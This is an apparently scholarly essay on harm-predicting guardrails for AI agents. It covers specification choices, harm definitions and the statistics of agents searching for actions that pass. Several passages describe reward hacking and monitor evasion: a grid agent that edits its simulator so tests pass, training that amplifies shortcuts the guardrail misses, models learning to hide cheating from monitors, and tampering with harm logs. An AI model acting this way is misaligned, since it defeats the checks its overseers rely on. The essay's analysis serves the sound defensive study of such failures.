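Suppose the specification for a company's file server forbids deleting live files and leaking data. Somebody has stolen an employee's password, and the company asks the agent to deal with it. If the agent resets that password, there is a 2% chance that the thief has already found another way in and will delete or leak something. If the agent disables every account on the server, including the administrators', the chance falls to 0.01%. A perfect predictor reports these figures. With C at 1%, the guardrail blocks the reset and allows the lockout, and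 300 employees can't work until somebody rebuilds the accounts. The total risk of harm from the lockout is almost 100%, but the guardrail measures only 0.01 percentage points of it because the specification doesn't cover loss of access. Lowering C wouldn't help, because the lockout would still pass at any threshold down to 0.01%.

The company can add "no user loses access" to the specification, which fixes this case. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that developers can usually patch an objective against a particular failure once they know about it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor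 reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. It scores very well on both outages and tests while a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely.

A guardrail would approve both changes if its H were "more outages than last month, or a failed simulation test". It could catch them if H were "a regional blackout within a year", but the predictor would then have to forecast a rare event months ahead. Outages and test results are easier to predict and check, so people are tempted to specify those instead of the blackout.

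### Lists, formulas, labels and sentences

The simplest specification is a list of forbidden states, such as "a live file is missing" or "an outsider can read the customer records". Anyone can see what the list covers, and a program can often check each item. But each item describes the server at a single moment. A locked account is normal for five minutes after somebody mistypes a password but serious if it lasts two days, and a snapshot of the server doesn't show how long the account has been locked.

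Temporal logic, which software engineers use to verify programs and circuits, adds order and time. Two rules for the file server might be

always (account locked → restored within 60 minutes)

always (file deleted → backed up at some earlier time).

A program can check a log against such formulas, which also define the exact event whose probability the predictor has to estimate. Without the deadline in the upper formula, no log could ever show a violation, because the system might still restore the account later. The lower formula is flawed because a single backup from three years ago satisfies it, even if the file has changed every day since. The author could require a backup made since the last change, but temporal logic only makes the relations between terms precise, so the author would still have to decide whether a backup counts if nobody has ever tried to restore it.

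People can also label examples as harmful or harmless and let the predictor learn the distinction. A reviewer who sees a lockout will recognize it as harmful even if nobody had thought to forbid it, but the predictor can learn this only if the examples include a lockout or something like it. The same labels also fit more than one rule. If every harmful deletion in the set involved customers' files and every harmless one involved test files, the labels don't determine whether deleting employees' files is harmful. Bengio and colleagues (2024) call it impractical to label by hand the many examples that a safety rule would need.

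A sentence in ordinary language can cover many harms. "Do not seriously disrupt the company's work" forbids the lockout even if its author never thought of lockouts, but it is unclear whether it forbids a ten-minute restart at noon. Broad wording leaves out fewer harms but makes it harder to tell whether a particular outcome counts as one. A company can use several forms together, with H true if the outcome violates any of them, so that the exact rules cover the known dangers and the sentence covers some of the others.

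### One rule with two readings

Bengio and colleagues propose treating ambiguity as another source of uncertainty for the predictor. It would learn to translate a sentence into formal statements and spread its probability over the possible translations. In their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI, they require that the predictor not confidently exclude the reading people intended unless the data warrant it, a condition they call *semantic coverage*.

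Suppose the rule is "Do not delete customer data", and the agent proposes to delete a web server log that is more than 90 days old and contains customers' names. On a narrow reading, "customer data" means files that customers uploaded. The deletion then breaks the rule with a probability of 0.1%, in case an upload has strayed into the log folder. On a broad reading, the phrase means any data about customers, and the probability is 99%. The guardrail's verdict depends on how much weight the predictor gives to the broad reading:

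| Weight of the broad reading | P(H) | Verdict with C at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | Allow |
| 0.5% | 0.6% | Allow |
| 3% | 3.1% | Block |
| 50% | 49.6% | Block |

The verdict changes at a weight of about 0.9%.

The agent can search a folder for links, but it can't search the server to learn how a rule's writer meant it to be read. The quickest way to find out is to ask. If nobody asks, one misreading can affect many actions. Suppose the broad reading has a weight of 0.5% and the agent deletes 1,000 such logs, with the guardrail allowing each deletion at an estimated risk of 0.6%. There is then a 99.5% chance that about one deletion breaks the rule and a 0.5% chance that about 990 do. If the risks were independent, about six deletions would break it.

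Two readings of a rule can also require opposite actions. "Protect customer data" might mean that the company should keep the data safe from loss, or that it should delete the data as soon as the law no longer requires it. If each reading has a weight of 50%, deleting an old record and keeping it each have a 50% probability of breaking the rule. A fixed threshold of 1% blocks the deletion, even though keeping the record is no safer. The release limit in the Scientist AI design allows the deletion, because the log-odds of H are the same with and without it. If the weight of the "keep it safe" reading rises to 60%, the difference in log-odds becomes 0.81, and a limit of g = 0.1 blocks the deletion.

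This all assumes that the predictor's candidate readings include the intended one and that the predictor gives it a sensible weight. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a premise, which they support with informal arguments and suggest testing. One of their tests is to paraphrase or translate a statement and see whether the predictor's answer changes. A predictor that gives a 0.5% risk to "deleting customer records" and a 20% risk to "removing client records" has no stable reading of the rule. Such tests can reveal unstable readings, but a predictor could pass them all while consistently misreading the rule.

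### Harmful compared with what?

A rule that uses the word "harm", unlike a list of forbidden states, requires a choice of what to compare the outcome with. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way 20% of patients die, so a guardrail whose H is "the patient dies" gives both treatments a 20% probability of harm. But doctors prefer treatment 1, because everyone who dies after it would also have died untreated.

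Richens and colleagues define harm by comparison with a default action, here no treatment:

harm = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)).

In this formula, y is the outcome that followed action a, y* is an outcome the same patient might have had under the default action, and U is the patient's utility. The maximum keeps benefits from canceling harms. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies who would otherwise have lived. It is zero for treatment 1. For treatment 2 it is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, since half of the patients it kills would have recovered untreated. With C at 5% and H defined this way, a guardrail allows treatment 1 and blocks treatment 2.

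The predictor cannot make this distinction from outcome data alone, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. If a trial shows only that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with the drug, the share of treated patients who die but would have lived without the drug could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. Only a causal account of how the drug works narrows that range. A specification based on counterfactual harm therefore avoids blocking good treatments, but it makes harm harder to predict.

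*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default *utility* where Richens and colleagues use a default action. An action harms someone if the person ends up below the default utility and taking that action rather than some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, they change the action while holding some other facts as they actually were. In an example they take from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so simply comparing what happens with and without the heart attack shows no harm. But if one holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he survives without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

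The default utility distinguishes harming someone from failing to help them. A person who decides not to give a friend a set of golf clubs leaves the friend worse off than if they had given the clubs, but does no harm unless the friend was entitled to expect them. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage because it lets people see exactly what they disagree about.

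Richens and colleagues reply with a case in which the definitions clearly disagree about whether an officer's choice harms a soldier. The soldier is drowning, and the officer, who is on the bank, has a duty to help if he can. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter shoots the soldier dead.

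Under the counterfactual definition, the officer's decision did not harm the soldier, because the soldier would also have died in a rescue attempt. Under the causal definition it did, because we may hold fixed the fact that the sharpshooter waiting for a rescue never fired. If the officer then attempts a rescue, the other sharpshooter doesn't fire either, and the soldier lives. Richens and colleagues consider this a false alarm, since no choice open to the officer could have saved the soldier. They seem right about this case, at least for a guardrail, which has to choose among the actions that are actually available.

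The choice of default action can cause the opposite error. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a standard medicine to a patient who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the clinical guidelines, the doctor took it, so the harm is zero by definition. Richens and colleagues answer that the natural default in this case is no treatment, which gives a harm above zero. Similarly, a guardrail with a specification such as "no worse than standard procedure" can never block the standard procedure, even when the predictor forecasts that it is about to go badly wrong.

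On the file server, the two definitions give different answers when two things threaten the same files. Suppose the agent proposes to delete a folder that a faulty cleanup job will otherwise delete at midnight. The agent's deletion does no harm compared with doing nothing, which is the comparison the Scientist AI's release limit also relies on. It does harm under the causal definition, because the agent, not the job, destroys the files. Richens and colleagues offer a version of their measure that ignores effects running through other parties, but the user has to choose which effects to ignore. The causal test can also take a lot of computation. With 20 relevant variables, a program that checks every possible set of facts to hold fixed has about a million sets to try for each alternative action.

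Bengio and colleagues favor neither definition in their 2024 paper. A developer can build H from either one, but the choice affects which actions the guardrail blocks.

### What happens to values that nobody mentioned

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about objectives that leave out something people value. In their model, the world has L attributes, and people are better off with more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Designers give an AI system an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the system maximizes it.

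If the system settles in some final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. People value ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention. The objective mentions only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with these two at 1 and the other two at 7, and no attribute can fall below zero:

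| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The incomplete objective makes people better off at first, so the early results would encourage the designers, but people end up worse off than they started.

The main theorem gives conditions under which the system will eventually push people's utility below any given level, however low. At least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough, and changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be closed and bounded.) The second condition holds, for example, if benefits and costs add up separately across attributes, costs never become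 negligible, and the benefit of each attribute relative to its cost in resources shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows. If the second condition fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete objective that a system could pursue without this guaranteed loss.

The theorem also assumes that the system never stops and that nobody corrects it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep benefiting if they regularly revise the objective to include what currently matters most, provided the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to the pace of revision.

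### From objectives to constraints

A guardrail's specification is a constraint, so once P(H) is below C, the agent gains nothing by lowering it further. The specification alone therefore gives the agent no reason to sacrifice the things it omits. The theorem does not describe an agent that rebuilds a test environment and then stops, and a short list of forbidden outcomes may work well for such an agent.

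The theorem also applies if an agent constrained by a guardrail is maximizing an incomplete objective. Suppose the website's guardrail keeps diversity from falling below 5. Revenue and engagement now end at about 6.1 each and diversity at 5, for a utility of 17.2, up from 14.1. But well-being, which is in neither the objective nor the constraint, still falls to its minimum of 0.

This holds in general for constraints that set floors. The main theorem holds whatever the minimums of all but one attribute are, so a guardrail that raises those minimums doesn't affect the conclusion. The conclusion follows if the objective and the constraint both leave out even one attribute that can fall far enough. A real guardrail limits the *probability* of crossing a floor, so it is a looser constraint than the one in this argument.

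Constraints can also remove the problem entirely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system keeps every attribute that its objective omits at its starting value, and the objective values the others correctly, any gain in the system's score is a real gain for people. A guardrail could try to enforce this with a rule against all side effects. But they note that it is hard to keep a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. On the file server, almost every useful action changes something the task didn't mention, such as a timestamp or the free space on a disk.

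Marklund and colleagues estimate how much information a safe objective has to contain. They study objectives that score outcomes and an agent that knows its environment and maximizes its score perfectly. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety level V, which lies between the value of acting at random and the much lower value of perfectly pursuing an unrelated goal. Under their conditions random behavior is safe, because an incompetent agent could hardly get a change to the grid's software accepted, let alone cause a blackout. To keep a perfect maximizer at or above V, the objective must contain at least

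D / p bits

of information about what people want. Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. D is the relative entropy between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with a probability close to the value of pursuing the unrelated goal. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs about 4 billion bits. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so people would have to label about 4 billion examples if they chose the examples without regard to the answers.

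The figure is so large because p is so small. An agent can rarely produce one exact sequence of future events, so the objective has to specify enough safe alternatives for whatever circumstances arise. The theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, and they argue that p stays tiny if all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable and the result of each action is certain. This is the weakest step, because an agent can almost always achieve some outcome in a group as broad as "nothing on the server changes". If people value all the outcomes in that group equally, p is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to about 4 bits.

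A guardrail can usually reach such an outcome by refusing, which leaves things as they are. But adding an absolute ban on certain outcomes to a fixed objective creates a new fixed objective, which gives the banned outcomes the lowest possible score. If the agent maximizes this new objective perfectly, the theorem applies to it, and the specification has to supply whatever information the original objective lacks. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, weakly pursuing an objective with very little information can still do better than acting at random. So how complete a specification needs to be depends on how hard the agent behind the guardrail optimizes.

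### Whether anyone can specify harm well enough

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H to people and call it an important and very difficult normative question. They write that specifying harm well enough to withstand optimization would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. But they consider an imperfect H good enough for their purposes, because H affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system. Training never rewards the predictor for avoiding H, so it creates no pressure to find gaps in the definition.

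This defends the predictor well but the whole system less well, because the argument about training doesn't cover the guarded agent, which may be optimizing hard. The paper's safety theorem holds for whatever event H the designers choose, but it doesn't limit harm outside that event. Whether an imperfect H is enough to prevent harm therefore depends on the agent and on what the designers left out.

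Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* raises a more basic doubt about whether people can formalize harm in the physical world at all. On a file server, "the user can log in" has an exact meaning that a program can test, but "the patient is injured" depends on a body that no formula describes completely. A proof about a simplified body may not hold for a real one. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI, the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues set out, answer that a specification can still be useful if it covers a narrow domain or only part of what matters.

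The answer is convincing for narrow systems. An agent that can only move files between two folders can cause few kinds of harm, and a careful engineer might list nearly all of them. Restricting what the agent can do directly reduces the harm outside H, which improving the predictor cannot do. For an agent that can write and run any program, send messages and spend money, a partial specification still reduces the risk of the harms it names, but it gives little basis for estimating the risk of the rest.

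Bengio and colleagues rely on ordinary language because it avoids the need for a formula. However, the predictor must then interpret the rule, and it is hard to prove that it does so correctly. One harm they suggest specifying is that the system has meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. This is sensible because many different dangerous plans would involve such a step. A guardrail using this specification would probably have stopped the agent on the file server from disabling the administrators' accounts, but not from disabling everyone else's.

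Their chatbot example shows how easily a careful definition can leave people out. The chatbot is meant to support mental health, and H is severe mental harm to a certain number of *initially healthy* users. Read literally, H excludes harm to users who were already ill, and a mental health chatbot would have many of them.

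## What happens when the agent searches for an action that passes

Testers measure a predictor's miss rate by giving it a fixed set of dangerous actions and calculating the share it lets through. This rate describes a single check of one action from that set. An agent may draft several versions of an action, or revise a blocked one until it passes, and only a version with a low enough harm estimate runs. If the predictor sometimes underestimates harm, those errors will be more common among the actions that run than among the actions in the test.

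### Why underestimates collect among the actions that pass

Suppose the agent on the file server drafts several ways of freeing disk space, each with a 10% chance of destroying live files. The predictor's estimates, in log-odds, scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, so they are right on average. With C at 1%, a single draft passes only if its estimate comes out about 2.4 too low, which happens 0.8% of the time. If the agent submits the draft with the lowest estimate, the error grows with the number of drafts:

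| Drafts | Average error of the lowest estimate | Typical reported risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 3 | −0.85 | 4.5% |
| 16 | −1.77 | 1.9% |
| 100 | −2.51 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | −3.24 | 0.4% |

With 100 drafts, the lowest estimate typically falls below the threshold, although no draft is any safer than the others.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The figure for three drafts matches the paper's example, which is quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*. In that example, three options are all worth zero, and the highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations above zero.

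This bias can arise even if the agent doesn't compare estimates. Marks (2013) points out in *The Satisficer's Curse* that it arises whenever someone accepts an option because its estimate meets a threshold, which is how a guardrail works. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate the size of the bias in one case. Applied to a guardrail, their calculation implies that an action whose true log-odds of harm are above the threshold by one standard deviation of the predictor's error passes about 16% of the time. When it passes, the predictor has understated its log-odds by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

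Hu and Tang also separate the error that all candidates share from the error specific to each. Picking the candidate with the best score favors those whose individual errors make them look better, but it doesn't change the average shared error. If the predictor doesn't know that a folder contains links, it underestimates the harm of every plan to delete the folder, and drafting more plans doesn't increase that error.

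Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that adjusts each estimate toward what is typical of such options. A calibrated predictor has in effect done this already, so its estimate for the lowest-rated action in a random batch is still right on average. In the example above, an adjusted predictor would rate every draft near 10%. But the adjustment is right only for the mix of actions the predictor was calibrated on, and an agent changes that mix when it keeps trying.

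### A thousand tries

Suppose each dangerous proposal passes with a probability of one in 1,000, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n proposals passes is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 1% for 10 proposals, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. An agent that submits a revision every ten seconds gets through 1,000 in under three hours. To keep the total below 1%, the miss rate would have to be about one in 100,000. Establishing that would take about 300,000 dangerous test cases without a miss.

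The number of earlier blocks is also evidence about whether the proposal that finally passes is dangerous. Suppose one task in 1,000 has no safe solution, so every proposal for it is dangerous, and all proposals for other tasks are safe. The guardrail misses 0.1% of dangerous proposals and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, and its errors are again independent.

| Blocks before a proposal passes | Share of passing proposals that are dangerous |
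|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 99% |

A predictor that judges each proposal without a record of earlier blocks gives the same estimate in every row. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this pattern for programs checked by faulty tests. The model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the hard tasks that remain, wrong programs are more likely to pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) likewise found that, in mathematical reasoning, a larger share of accepted answers was wrong when the model had needed more attempts.

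A revised proposal usually resembles the one before it, so the verdicts are rarely independent. Suppose the predictor always recognizes 90% of dangerous plans, however the agent words them, and misses each version of the other 10% with a probability of 1%. The miss rate for single proposals is still one in 1,000, but after 1,000 attempts at one plan, the chance that a version has passed is about 10%, compared with 63% if the verdicts were independent. If every version of a plan got the same verdict, the chance would stay at 0.1%. Testers would have to submit many versions of the same plan to distinguish these cases, because the miss rate for single proposals is the same in all of them. The 10% and 0.1% figures hold only while the agent sticks to one plan.

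Feedback from the guardrail can help the agent find an action that passes. If the first proposal has a 0.1% chance of passing, and the explanation for each refusal multiplies the next proposal's chance by 1.01, the chance that at least one proposal passes reaches 63% after about 240 attempts. Asking the predictor to judge the same proposal again adds less protection than it seems to, because repeated checks of one proposal are not independent, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes.

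A simple countermeasure is to halt the agent after, say, five blocks. If the predictor's errors are independent, this limits the chance that a dangerous proposal passes to 0.5% per task, and five false alarms in a row would stop only one harmless task in 10 billion. If the false alarms share a cause, such as a folder that the predictor always rates as risky, harmless tasks will stop much more often. The limit also has to apply across tasks, since 200 tasks with five attempts each again add up to 1,000 attempts. *BioZero* (2024), which uses the same retry formula for biometric logins, points out that enforcing such a limit requires a lasting record of rejections.

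### A robot that takes only actions predicted to be safe

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the selection effect with a simulated robot arm. At each decision, a model proposes up to 75 short movements. A checker simulates each one to predict whether it will break a safety rule, such as not touching a human hand. The researchers deliberately gave the checker errors, for example by adding about 10 centimeters of noise to the predicted positions of objects. They then scored the chosen movement again in an accurate simulation.

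In one analysis, Khattar and colleagues discarded every movement that the checker predicted to be unsafe and chose whichever of the rest made the most progress on the task. This rule chose an unsafe movement 95 times with 5 candidates per decision and 161 times with 75. They conclude that no rule based on the checker's own predictions can filter out these movements. Part of the increase may be the retry effect again, because the count leaves out a decision until a candidate passes, and in some decisions none of the first 5 may have passed.

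Overall, considering more candidates did not make the robot less safe. In full runs, where it weighed predicted safety against progress, the robot broke a rule in 10.3% of runs with one candidate and 9.1% with 75. With an accurate checker, the rate with 75 candidates was 4.5%, so the checker's errors removed most of the benefit. On a few tasks, more candidates led to more violations. When the robot had to place a banana, violations rose from 40% of runs with 5 candidates to 80% with 50, though each figure comes from only ten runs.

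When the robot followed the scores less strictly, picking at random among the candidates but favoring those with higher scores, violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2% for one kind of error and from 9.5% to 7.2% for another. No single setting was best for every kind of error.

### Innocent revision, training and intent

An agent that revises a plan because the guardrail blocked it may not know that the new plan is dangerous. Its unsafe proposals then pass by chance, and a developer can still measure how often tasks end in harm. The developer fixes C, runs the agent on a random sample of tasks, including all its revisions, and records whether any harm gets through in each task. If about 3,000 tasks produce no harm, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% per task. Conformal risk control is harder to apply here because it chooses C from a log of past actions. A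 stricter C would have blocked more of those actions, and the agent would have written revisions that the log doesn't contain.

Training can lead an agent to exploit a guardrail's mistakes more often, even if the agent doesn't intend to. Suppose a guardrail catches 99.9% of dangerous shortcuts, except for one rare kind that it catches only half the time. That kind accounts for one shortcut in 10,000. The developer withholds the reward whenever the guardrail blocks an action, and after each round the agent uses each kind of shortcut in proportion to the rewards that kind earned. The rare kind makes up 4.8% of shortcuts after one round and 96% after two, so the guardrail's miss rate rises from 0.1% to 2.5% and then to 48%. Real training is usually more gradual, but it also rewards the shortcuts the guardrail misses. As *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) observes, the search needs only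 repeated feedback, not access to the checker's code.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained a model to write programs, using faulty tests as the source of reward. In 12% to 14% of the batches where any program passed, every passing program was wrong, so those batches rewarded only wrong programs. The researchers did not detect the model learning to exploit the tests. Training made existing kinds of wrong program more common among those that passed, much as in the example of the rare shortcut.

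In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models penalized whenever a monitor detected cheating still learned to cheat, and learned to respond in ways that made the monitor less accurate. Simulated monitors that were less accurate but had uncorrelated errors gave better results. A likely reason is that an agent can learn to exploit a consistent mistake but not a random one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) likewise describes random noise as fairly harmless if the training method is stable, and errors that change how outputs rank as more damaging.

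A developer who watches only the monitor may not notice the problem. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites earlier work in which the monitored score fell while the behavior continued. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. When detected cheating earns nothing, concealed cheating spreads on tasks the agent can't solve honestly, because honest attempts at those tasks also earn nothing.

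An agent that intends to get past the guardrail does not propose actions at random. If there are a billion ways to do some damage and the predictor misses one in a million, 1,000 of them still pass, and the average miss rate gives no indication of how hard they are to find. A limit on blocks also loses much of its force if the agent can predict the verdicts, since it can discard failing drafts before submitting any. The surviving guarantees are:

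| Guarantee | Innocent revision | Trained against the verdicts | Intends to get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate on single proposals | For first proposals only | No | No |
| Harm rate per whole task | While the agent and tasks stay the same | After a new test of the finished agent | No |
| Conformal limit on harm | If it covers whole tasks at a fixed C | After recalibration on the finished agent | No |
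| Pessimistic bound from an exact posterior | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for a trained agent require fresh tasks and something other than the guardrail to judge harm. Hu and Tang note that the usual guarantees no longer hold if test items are reused or if the best of several candidates is chosen before the test. A developer who trains ten versions of an agent and releases the one with the fewest blocks has also selected for passing the guardrail, even if the guardrail's verdicts never affected a reward.

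### When agent and predictor share a blind spot

An agent that means no harm proposes a dangerous action only when it has mistaken it for a safe one. The figure that matters is then how often the predictor misses the *agent's* mistakes, which may be much higher than its miss rate on dangerous actions in general. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models wrongly accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

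P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the agent mistakes 10% of dangerous commands for safe ones, and the predictor mistakes 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 0.5% of the commands, so the predictor misses 5% of the agent's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong about 2.5% of the commands, and the predictor misses a quarter of the agent's mistakes. If the agent makes every mistake that the predictor makes, the predictor misses half of the agent's mistakes.

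If the agent and the predictor are built on the same model, they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. For example, if the agent treats a link as an ordinary folder, a predictor with the same training may too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between models that are individually accurate.

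Using a model from another family did little to reduce shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models in five families. With one method of judging claims from the models' internal activity, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another method, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's output. On fixed claims, then, accuracy matters at least as much as independence. Independence seems to matter more during training against a monitor, because training keeps pushing the agent toward whatever the monitor misses.

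A developer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give both models pairs of statements in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. Counting these cases gives only a lower limit on shared errors, because the test misses pairs where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

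### Defenses against a searching agent

Bengio and colleagues prove a pessimistic bound that holds for every possible action at once, so no search can find an exception as long as the true theory is in the plausible set. But a neural network that only approximates the posterior will underestimate the risk of some actions, and an agent may find them. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". Raising α makes the guardrail more usable but weakens it where a search is most dangerous. In the exploding bandit game, a large α usually led to underestimates for the riskiest arms.

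An agent could also look for actions whose harm nobody records. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories, one in which H means that harm has occurred and another in which it means that somebody has recorded harm. Both make the same predictions until the recording fails, and after that the data favor the second, which is wrong. With a small enough α, the plausible set very probably contains both theories until the first failure. If the true theory counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can therefore block the first attempt to tamper.

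The 2026 argument for the Scientist AI depends on a predictor's errors being unlikely to coincide by chance. In the mental health example, Bengio and colleagues consider 10,000 safety-critical replies. If the predictor has a 1% chance of misjudging each one, the probability that all of them pass is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as a rough illustration, and it would not apply to a chatbot that rewrote each reply until it passed. If 1% of the drafts of each harmful reply pass, the chatbot needs about 100 drafts per reply, or a million in all. Bengio and colleagues say their theorem does not cover adversarial queries or agents built on the predictor.

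Wider safety margins help against random errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the lowest of 1,000 estimates is on average 3.2 standard deviations too low, and the lowest of a million is 4.9 too low. A moderate extra margin is therefore enough when the agent searches a thousand times as many actions, provided that very large errors are as rare as the bell curve implies. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold when the predictor's estimate is uncertain.

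Another proposed safeguard is to refuse contradictory or extremely improbable queries. A conditional probability is a ratio, and if the context is impossible, its numerator and denominator are both zero, so any answer satisfies the training objective. If the context is very improbable, small numerical errors can greatly change the answer. But detail alone makes a context improbable. Fifty independent details, each with a probability of one half, have a joint probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, and an ordinary folder listing contains more than fifty details. With a fixed cut-off, the guardrail would refuse most real work, so it would have to compare each context's probability with that of similarly detailed contexts.

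Keeping the predictor's verdicts out of the agent's training removes the most direct pressure on the agent to learn to fool the predictor. *Fixed or just hidden?* recommends removing the reward for cheating instead of penalizing detected cheating, so that the agent gains nothing by hiding it. For instance, developers can make test files read-only, score programs on tests that the agent never sees, and drop tasks that have no solution. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 Scientist AI proposal partly conflicts with keeping verdicts out of training, because it would also use the guardrail to evaluate an agent during training and suggest changes. A developer could reserve a separate predictor for deployment, but training could still teach the agent to exploit any errors the two predictors share.

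A predictor at least as capable as the agent should recognize any danger that the agent recognizes, given the same information and enough time. Bengio and colleagues propose letting the predictor reason for longer about doubtful cases and generate explanations that close a loophole when one appears. This would help more against an agent that knowingly hides a danger than against innocent revision, where the agent has not recognized the danger. More accurate models have also been found to share more of their errors, which makes the predictor more likely to miss a danger that the agent missed.

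Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a guardrail could guarantee safety if the agent hides its goals. They expect stronger guarantees to require constraints on the agent's design, and suggest starting with an agent made from a Scientist AI. This could remove much of the reason to expect the agent to intentionally seek harmful actions that pass the guardrail. But if the guardrail were built on the same model, it would probably make many of the same unintentional mistakes as the agent.

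## Whether the predictor itself can be trusted to report harm

A predictor can underestimate a risk because it lacks evidence or reasons badly. It could also work out that a deletion will destroy live files and still report a risk of 0.1%. A guardrail that relies on the reported number would then allow the deletion, even if the predictor's model of the file server was accurate.

### When the record of harm is wrong

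Predictors learn about harm from records, so a predictor may confuse harm with recorded harm, and a searching agent could exploit that mistake. Suppose that each night a script on the company's file server records any loss of live files in an incident log, and the predictor learns from that log. Under the "lost" theory, H is true when live files have been lost, and under the "logged" theory, H is true when the log shows a loss.

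As long as the script works, no log entry can change the odds between the two theories. If the prior favored "logged" by three to one, the odds are still three to one after 10 million actions. Bengio and colleagues therefore don't expect the true theory to prevail by default, even if every record is correct.

Suppose the script breaks, and an action destroys live files without leaving an entry. The "lost" theory assigned a probability of 1% to a clean log, and the "logged" theory assigned nearly 100%, so each such loss cuts the odds of "lost" by a factor of about 100. If the theories started out equally probable, the posterior probability of "lost" is about 1% after one loss, 0.01% after two and one in a million after three. With α at 0.00005, "lost" drops out of the plausible set at the third loss. From then on the guardrail estimates the chance of a log entry, and it gives low ratings to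 actions that destroy files while the script is down. The theorem about the plausible set doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that the true theory generates the data, and here the data come from a broken script.

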